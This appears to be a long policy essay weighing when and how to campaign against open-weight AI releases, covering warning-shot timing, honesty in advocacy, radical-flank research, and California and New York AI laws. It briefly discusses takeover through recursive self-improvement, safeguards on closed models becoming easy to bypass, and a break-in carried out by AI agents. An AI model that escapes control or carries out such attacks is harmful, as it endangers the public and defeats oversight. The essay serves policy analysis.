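### What if AI improves too fast for a warning?

Alexander himself says the strongest objection is that bioterrorism is very rare and AI is improving very fast. So perhaps nobody will attempt an attack in the short time between AI making attacks twice as effective and making them a thousand times as effective.

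Going from two to a thousand takes about nine doublings. If each doubling takes *d* years, the interval lasts 9*d* years. If attacks that investigators recognise as AI-assisted happen at random, at an average rate of *λ* a year, the chance of seeing none in that interval is

e^(−9*λd*).

The table uses invented values for both.

| Time for attacks to become twice as effective | Chance of no warning, with one recognised attack every five years | Chance of no warning, with one recognised attack a year |
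|---|---|---|
| One month | 86% | 47% |
| Four months | 55% | 5% |
| One year | 17% | 0.01% |

So the argument for waiting is fairly sound if progress is gradual and attacks are common, but weak if progress is fast and attacks are rare. Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, which would move us from the middle column towards the right-hand one. He also thinks hacking alone will get enough attention, but this depends on governments responding with a broad ban. If they restricted only models that are good at hacking, developers could go on publishing models that are dangerous in biology.

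A warning also has to leave enough time to act. Suppose the first attack made with an open model is twice as effective as it would have been without AI, and a government then needs six months to stop new releases. If effectiveness doubles every four months, the models public by then would make attacks nearly six times as effective as they were without AI. If it doubles every month, attacks would be 128 times as effective.

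Even a quick ban would leave existing copies in circulation, and punishing misuse afterwards can't remove them. Mcmurchie (2026) argues in *You can't patch yesterday's AI* that by 2035 it will be trivial to get round the safeguards on today's best closed models, or on open equivalents published soon after, while some of the models' abilities, above all in biology, will be just as deadly as they are now. Mcmurchie admits that the attacks in the essay are guesswork, but the point about old copies doesn't depend on them.

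In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people in the United States. Inspectors tracked down nearly all the remaining stock, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Alexander expects this kind of reaction, but it came quickly enough in this case because the medicine was in bottles that inspectors could collect.

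His argument therefore also holds only if the models already public when governments act remain too weak to cause a catastrophe, even after years of post-release improvement. This is easier to believe about hacking than about biology, because defenders can repair software. Governments may also react badly. A reader of Greenblatt's essay thought COVID-19 had made society "dumber and more reactive", and feared that a wave of bioterrorism might damage people's judgement when they most needed it.

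Open release could, on the other hand, make the warning come earlier. Many people will try to misuse a published model, and some will expose what it can do while models are still fairly weak. If a developer keeps a model for internal use, nobody outside the company tests it this way, so its abilities can grow far before the public learns of them.

### Preparing without a campaign

The 1938 drug law also supports Mowshowitz's point about groundwork. Its advocates had been trying to get a bill through Congress since 1933, so legislators had a bill to pass when the deaths made it popular.

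This groundwork doesn't require a public fight. In *robo's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer robo (2024) complained that people worried about AI were still making the mistake of "not preparing for 40% agreement". If something like mass unemployment suddenly persuaded 40% of people that AI might take over, governments could do a great deal, but robo saw almost no work on what they should do. For open weights, a plan could specify which test results would stop a release, who would run the tests, and how hospitals and software companies should respond to dangerous copies already circulating. Mowshowitz and his critic could both support writing such a plan. Some supporters of open release might still see it as an attack, as Iaso did with Anthropic's proposal.

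But a ready plan is of little use if nobody can pass it when the crisis comes. *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues that stopping the AI race is becoming exponentially harder, economically and politically, and will probably be impossible within a few years, however great the danger. Alexander expects resistance to collapse after the first disaster. The two forecasts are compatible, since resistance could grow during quiet years and still fall sharply after a shock. But if companies grow more dependent on open models, it may take a bigger disaster to overcome their opposition. Anyone who advises waiting is assuming that the first disaster will change policy without doing intolerable harm.

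The essay recommends a moratorium on hardware rather than a campaign against open weights. It describes hardware as the only physical choke point in the supply of AI, and one reason it gives for the moratorium is that it would also limit open models.

### Should advocates target frontier development instead?

In November 2026 danielms reached a conclusion close to the critic's in 2023. danielms argued that the main danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems until nobody can contain them. In this account, today's open models can't do this alone, and companies that trail the frontier lack the enormous computing power the research would take. danielms therefore thought advocates should ask governments to stop frontier development. A bill to do so, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, was already before the US Congress.

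This advice makes sense for people whose main fear is takeover, and it lets them avoid a fight with everyone who uses open models. It does much less to reduce misuse. If governments froze only the leading closed models, open developers could keep improving theirs. AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking, so they might reach the frozen frontier within about half a year, though progress could slow without newer closed models to learn from.

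A limit on all large training runs, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, would prevent that, but it would also end new open frontier models. Alexander thinks it is acceptable for advocates to support a policy that incidentally damages open weights if it is good for other reasons, but he asks them to admit the damage and not present it as an advantage.

### Could open models reduce the larger risk?

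Ryan Greenblatt gives people worried about AI takeover a reason to tolerate some dangerous releases. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, he argues that open models help safety researchers outside AI companies, who can use the weights to retrain a model however they like, study it without refusals, and examine its internals. He also expects open models to make the public more aware of what AI can do, which might help prevent a takeover or stop people from using AI to stage a coup.

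He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects takeover and other AI-related causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. In a world of eight billion people, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths. He estimates that open models that help amateurs with bioweapons would kill 100,000 people a year, so a year of open release would save as many lives as it took if it reduced the 1.6 billion expected deaths by one part in 16,000.

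That seems a low bar, but the same arithmetic can count against open release. If a year of open release raised the larger toll by one part in 16,000, the expected harm would double. So the argument depends much more on whether open models raise or lower the risk of takeover than on how many people bioterrorists would kill. Greenblatt thinks they probably lower it, but says he does not fully justify this. He accepts that they also help outsiders make AI more capable, which is probably bad. One of his readers added that a country like North Korea, which probably can't build a frontier model, might be able to retrain an open one.

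Greenblatt also says the benefit would be much smaller if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. If he expected governments and companies to handle later risks well, he says, the benefit probably wouldn't be worth the deaths. Without the safety benefit, he would count these releases as harmful, with expected damage of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, so someone who worries mainly about bioterrorism can't rely on his conclusion.

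Researchers may also get most of the benefit from small models. The reader who found little safety work on DeepSeek's largest models noted that developers lose less by filtering biology out of a small model, since customers who want broad knowledge prefer large ones anyway. Someone replying in the same discussion saw a substantial chance that further open models would hardly matter to safety research, and some chance that they would be very important.

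At least one hard-liner has publicly accepted that open models have a benefit. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Critch asked people to acknowledge that these models had helped researchers study how language models work. Eliezer Yudkowsky did so and agreed that nothing else could fully replace this benefit, but he still thought the damage outweighed it. Mowshowitz agreed that open models had sped up such research, and asked whether weaker models or cooperation from AI companies could serve the same purpose.

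### Disputes about facts and disputes about tactics

Much of the apparent dispute over tactics between Mowshowitz and his critic comes from different forecasts of how supporters of open release would react to opposition and to evidence. If the two had agreed on that, they might well have agreed on when to start a campaign.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
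| Will a small disaster come before a large one? | Fact about AI and attackers | How fast models become more useful to attackers, and how often people attempt attacks |
| Do open models lower the risk of takeover? | Fact about research and competition | Which safety results needed large open models, and who else used the weights |
| Does early opposition harden supporters? | Fact about politics | Whether their views change after criticism, quiet releases or visible harm |
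| Should campaigners spend their influence on open weights or on frontier training? | Tactics | The answers above, and the chance of winning each campaign |
| How much harm is a freer AI market worth? | Values | Nothing that a researcher could measure |

Alexander's advice depends partly on his values. He thinks open weights are the only way for people to truly own the AI they use. He would be shocked if defenders prevented even a small disaster, but he thinks the potential benefits of open weights are large enough that their supporters deserve the chance to try. He admits that accepting billion-dollar hacks and anthrax deaths sounds callous. Someone who shared his forecasts but cared less about ownership might want to act sooner.

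### What does honesty require?

Alexander advises people who share his fears to say "here is our honest prediction, but we take no action". This would put early warnings on record, as one of Greenblatt's readers wanted. A public prediction can earn credibility without a campaign if it is specific and turns out to be right, but exaggeration can lose that credibility. Lambert thinks how the public hears a warning ultimately matters more than its exact words.

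People who privately think today's open models are safe have no duty to say so at every opportunity, but their silence can mislead when listeners will take it for doubt. A campaigner who believes Kimi K3 itself could not cause a catastrophe deceives listeners by calling its release reckless and letting them conclude that it could.

In 2023, Ngo called it a form of dishonesty to advocate strong restrictions by giving a reason far from one's main motive. By that demanding standard, someone who opposes a harmless release because of the precedent should say so, for example, "This model is probably harmless, but we oppose publishing it because we think it will make a more dangerous release harder to stop." This may persuade fewer people than a warning about the model would, but the people it persuades will know what they are supporting.

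People who are asked a direct question should answer it directly and say how sure they are. Someone who is 95% confident that no published model could cause a catastrophe should say so. Answering "Nobody has proved them safe" would be true but would hide most of what that person believes, although it is a fair answer from someone who can't tell.

Greenblatt advises against campaigning to stop the release of models that help amateurs with bioweapons. He can follow that advice honestly because he thinks such releases would probably do more good than harm. A reader who thinks they would do more harm than good could also choose not to campaign, but should not deny that belief when asked. Greenblatt published his estimate of the resulting deaths along with his conclusion, although opponents could easily quote the number against him.

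Opponents who think the present models are safe can also ask developers to state publicly what would make them stop publishing weights. They can do this at every release without pretending that the latest model is dangerous.

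## Does a hard line or a graduated one win more influence?

Hard-line opponents of open-weight AI think a firm refusal moves the debate. Supporters of a graduated position think officials are more likely to listen to people who accept most releases and object to a few. Influence can mean getting a law passed, making a proposal respectable enough to discuss, or being believed after something goes wrong, and one position may not be best for all three. Nobody seems to have run an experiment comparing the two positions on open weights, so the evidence comes from other movements, weather warnings, and AI laws on related subjects.

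### Making limits discussable

Sociologists call the most extreme groups in a movement its radical flank. These groups may help moderates by making them look reasonable, or hurt them by making the whole movement look unreasonable. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this on 2,772 people in two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Everyone read about two groups. The researchers varied the first group's aims and methods independently, and kept the description of the second, a moderate group, the same. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to end all fossil fuel use within a year or to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

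Radical methods slightly raised support for the moderates. The moderates' average rating was 5.25 instead of 5.01 in the animal experiment, and 73.15 instead of 69.31 in the climate experiment, which used a longer scale. Each difference is about 0.14 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen person who had read about radical methods would be more supportive than one from the other condition about 54% of the time. Simpson and colleagues warn that their design favours this result, because people read about the two groups in quick succession and could easily contrast them.

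Radical aims did not have this effect. When the first group stayed peaceful but made extreme demands instead of moderate ones, support for the moderates was 0.22 points higher in one experiment and 1.75 points higher in the other. Chance could easily explain both differences. This case is the most like the hard line on open weights, whose supporters write articles and don't attack data centres. In the animal experiment, extreme demands also cut support for the group that made them from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the loss that radical methods caused. A group that makes extreme demands but stays peaceful may therefore lose support without winning any for its allies.

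Evidence for the flank effect from a real campaign is similarly weak. In November 2022, the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, surveyed a representative sample of British adults just before the protests and 1,415 of the same people just after. Ostarek and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2024. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Each extra point of awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with a 0.09-point gain in a person's support for Friends of the Earth.

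But average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, so this link would account for about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support. The rest may have come from the United Nations climate summit, which overlapped with the protests. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil became slightly less supportive of climate policies, though chance could explain this.

Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, write that surveys around real events have supported the flank effect "to a very small extent". They found a clearer effect on the agenda, as Just Stop Oil got much more press coverage than Friends of the Earth or Greenpeace and forced politicians to address new oil and gas licences. Newspapers mostly covered the protests as disorder, and 1,353 articles that mentioned the group used the word "eco-zealots", but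 the campaign did not turn the public against the government's Net Zero policies. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which disruption also alienated people from the activists but not from the cause. Joly reports a similar result from Germany.

The AI debate may be less favourable to a radical flank. Few organisations campaign mainly against open weights, so moderates have hardly any extreme group to compare themselves with. Simpson and colleagues also warn that the effect could shrink or reverse if opponents persuade the public that a movement's factions are one group. Opponents in the AI debate are already trying this. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* (July 2026) quotes a Politico profile in which two leaders of the lobbying group Leading the Future call a loose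 collection of nonprofits, media outlets and technology executives "doomers".

Extreme warnings can change what people believe about AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines presenting AI as a threat to humanity's survival raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points in the two experiments that used a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias and job losses, so campaigners can probably talk about catastrophe without crowding out other worries. But people who come to see AI as more dangerous may still not want to limit open weights. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that prominent warnings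 about extinction increased public interest in AI regulation.

The evidence slightly favours having someone take a hard line if the aim is to get limits on open-weight AI discussed, because a radical group can force politicians to address a subject they would rather avoid. But Just Stop Oil got attention by stopping traffic and interrupting sports events, and a campaigner who merely declines to call Kimi K3 safe is unlikely to get nearly as much.

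### Passing a law

American voters seem to prefer rules to bans. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, who chose mandatory safety standards over a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. Yet they chose the same ban over no regulation by 63% to 17%. Similarly, 57% supported banning a local data centre when the alternative was one with no AI rules, but 38% did when the alternative came with safeguards. A hard line can therefore win a majority when the alternative is doing nothing, but lose much of that support when the alternative is regulation.

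The poll's questions did not mention open weights, so it is a limited guide to opinion on them. The standards option also included a promise of guardrails against bioweapons and loss of control, so people who chose it may have assumed that the standards would work. Agreement in a poll also may not lead politicians to act. PauseAI says a member of the European Parliament agreed with its campaigners but told them she could not act without public support.

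The best-known attempt at a graduated law in the United States was California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Llama 3.1 405B, the leading open model of the time, would have needed about 2.6 times as much training compute to qualify. Developers of covered models would have had to write a safety plan, pay for yearly audits and be able to shut the model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or damage on the scale of $500 million.

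State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, amended it to address open developers' complaints. The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer still controlled. Anyone who spent more than $10 million on large-scale further training would become responsible for the resulting model. Many opponents still attacked the bill as a threat to open source, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

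Mowshowitz thinks SB 1047 would not have meaningfully restricted open models. That is right about the models of 2024, but the bill's opponents reasonably worried about later ones. A developer would have had to consider what people might do with modified copies of its model, and it could not prevent modifications once the weights were public. For a sufficiently dangerous open model, this duty could have amounted to a ban. Hard-liners would get nothing they want from a graduated law that never had that effect.

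In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He thus used the threshold that spared most developers as an argument for the veto. A hard-line bill might have met the same objection, since it too would have had to define a frontier model.

Two narrower laws followed. Newsom signed California's SB 53, also by Wiener, in September 2025. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act that June, with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to SB 53. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises the duties that begin in January 2027.

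| Law | Main threshold | What it asks of a covered open-weight developer | Can it forbid publication? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | A safety plan, audits, and reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, including from modified copies | Yes | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for companies earning over $500 million a year | A published safety framework, a report on each new model, and reports of serious incidents within 15 days | No | In force since January 2026 |
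| RAISE Act | Frontier developers earning over $500 million a year | A published safety framework and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Neither of the two successful laws exempts open-weight developers, but few of their requirements are harder to meet when a developer publishes its weights. SB 53's provision on protecting weights covers those that large developers have not released, so they remain free to release weights. Companies that earn less than $500 million a year do not have to publish a safety framework. Incident reporting may also reveal less about open models, because developers cannot see what happens on private copies.

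This record favours modest demands, but it does not directly test the hard line. All three bills used thresholds, and no American legislature has voted on a ban on open frontier weights, so the record only compares a demanding graduated bill with two mild ones. SB 53 also had advantages that had little to do with its tone. After the veto, Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice, and their report helped shape the new bill. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and legislators had seen another year of AI progress.

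SB 1047 may have helped SB 53 pass by making it look moderate, as a radical flank might. But we can't tell from one sequence of bills in one state whether SB 1047 made SB 53 easier to pass or wasted a year.

Hard-liners can also object that a law is easy to pass when it prevents very little. If a ban on open frontier weights would reduce the risk four times as much as a reporting law, campaigning for the ban would do more good as long as its chance of passing was more than a quarter of the reporting law's. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers. But a reporting law can also give officials the staff and information they would need for a stricter law, which adds to its value.

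### Does moderation earn trust?

The SB 1047 argument came up again in the summer of 2026, after Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in late July. Mowshowitz, who had not yet read the bill, described it as essentially a federal version of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, add an emergency power to shut models down, and permanently override state laws. Its full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending. The first analysis Mowshowitz saw conceded that the bill would not kill open source, but still called it awful because a regulator could change the thresholds later.

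He thinks no law could satisfy this kind of objection, because a law cannot both guarantee that anyone may publish any model, whatever officials decide, and prevent catastrophic misuse. He raises the same problem with the AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill that would require large companies to be able to shut down their models in a crisis. Nobody can shut down every copy of an open-weight model, and the bill in effect exempts them. He still expected supporters of open release to fear that Congress or a regulator would later remove the exemption.

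Their fear has some basis, however. An exemption that an official can withdraw is a weaker promise than one written into law, and Volokh's work suggests that people accept a first step more readily when something firm blocks the next. Advocates of a graduated position could put the threshold in the statute and require a new vote to lower it. That would make the promise more credible but the law slower to respond when algorithms improve.

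Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed SB 1047, called the dispute "a repeat of SB 1047 discourse", except that many of the risks were now happening. Mowshowitz quotes him and complains that much of the response repeated old arguments about the 2024 bill. If so, amending that bill for open developers won its supporters little lasting goodwill, at least among people who argue about it online.

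Amodei's statement on open weights, published in the same weeks, got a more mixed reception. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) accepted his denial and grouped Anthropic with Nvidia, which had organised the July letter. The next day Masnick wrote that Anthropic was only making its position worse. He thought restrictions on open models would ensure that developers built the next generation of software on foreign ones, and he rejected the claim that distillation is theft. Mowshowitz considered the statement reasonable, but thought it generally wiser to say as little as possible during an online pile-on.

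Masnick's reaction shows that taking a moderate position doesn't prevent hostility. But it is poor evidence that a harder line would have done better, because Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit from the action against distillation that Amodei requested. A graduated position that fails to win over committed opponents like Masnick can still persuade a legislator who wants to act without banning a popular technology.

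What becomes law depends on money, rivalry with China and the 2026 incidents as well as on tone. Leading the Future has about $100 million and, according to Mowshowitz, mainly represents OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Because of the rivalry with China, the Trump administration has considered both restricting Chinese open models and helping American companies publish better ones. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited the Hugging Face break-in, and soon after the break-in Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that he was open to mandatory testing before release. If Congress passes a law in the next year, the break-in may be a bigger reason than any campaigner's choice of position.

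The evidence moderately favours the graduated line as a way to pass laws. Its supporters have won laws with thresholds and reporting duties, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, while hard-liners have yet to get a ban on open frontier weights to a vote. But neither of those laws would stop the release that hard-liners fear.

### Being believed after an incident

Opponents who object to every release risk being ignored when one is dangerous. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied this problem in *Cry Wolf* (1984). According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, he threatened laboratory subjects with painful shocks and then cancelled the shocks, and each false alarm made the warnings less credible.

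Outside the laboratory, the results are mixed. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, which makes them a useful test. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people what they had done after a recent warning. They estimated that the odds of people acting to protect themselves were about 18% lower in counties where the false-alarm rate was ten percentage points higher. But the true rate did not predict how common people thought false alarms were. Almost two thirds rated their frequency at one or two out of ten, although more than half the warnings in most areas were false. Trainor and colleagues caution that the link between false alarms and behaviour needs further corroboration.

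*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger study, found no such effect in four surveys with 4,162 participants in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. Lim and colleagues concluded that fears of a complacent public "may be overblown".

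False alarms about AI could damage critics' credibility more than false tornado warnings damage forecasters'. A tornado warning expires within hours, but a warning about an open model may have no clear end date. Companies that sell or host open models also have a financial reason to bring up failed warnings, while nobody profits from bringing up false tornado warnings. But whatever the critic's record, people asked to give up a cheap and useful model may want stronger evidence than people asked to shelter for part of an evening.

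The Hugging Face break-in suggests that a poor record of predictions need not end a group's influence. Mowshowitz concedes that open models have had to become more capable than he expected before they were unsafe. Yet he quoted the economist Paul Novosad, who wrote that although people had had fun with the bad predictions of "doomers", this event had happened almost exactly as they predicted. Mowshowitz says others dismissed it as hype or as a model following instructions. These are reactions on social media, so they don't show what most people thought. OpenAI's closed models carried out the attack, so it supports warnings about AI agents more strongly than warnings about open weights.

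Focus groups that summer give some idea of how an incident changes the way people respond to a warning. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which participants recorded their reactions as they heard a message. In July the message supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced those warnings with an account of the break-in, and people began to treat catastrophic risks as plausible. Most had not heard of the break-in, so it helped only once somebody explained it to them.

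Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two messages, and it also changed other parts of the script, so the break-in may not explain the whole difference. The participants also supported six proposed policies, including government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Campaigners may therefore have less need for the public to believe in catastrophe when they seek milder rules than when they seek a ban on open frontier weights, which would be hard to justify by present harms alone.

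Critics who accept some releases have an advantage that doesn't depend on psychology, because listeners can learn something about a particular model from their objections. In the earlier invented example of a release test, 5% of models are dangerous. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 releases, that is 40 dangerous models and 95 harmless ones, so an objection raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to about 30%. If another critic objects to all 1,000, the chance stays at 5%. Listeners can learn from the second critic that publishing weights is risky in general, but not which release should worry them most.

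Hard-liners can avoid false alarms by saying that they object to the permanence of publication and are not predicting harm from the latest model. But this earns them little credit later, because they haven't predicted anything specific. The evidence therefore modestly favours a graduated position for those who want to be believed after an incident, but only if they have said in advance which abilities they consider dangerous and what they expect to happen. A vague promise to object to "sufficiently capable" models would be no better than a general refusal.

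Critics can also lose trust by giving reassurance that turns out to be wrong. Nautilus describes an online experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues (2023) in which participants used forecasts for ten seasons to decide how much to spend on protection against extreme weather. Participants who got frequent false alarms spent less than those with more accurate forecasts. When forecasts often missed extreme seasons, participants spent more, even if the next season was forecast to be safe, because they had stopped trusting the forecasts.

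If a critic calls a model safe and someone soon uses it to cause a disaster, the public might similarly become more cautious about open models but less willing to believe the critic. Stating a probability would limit the loss of trust. If the critic had put the chance of serious danger at 5%, people would at least have known that the reassurance could be wrong.
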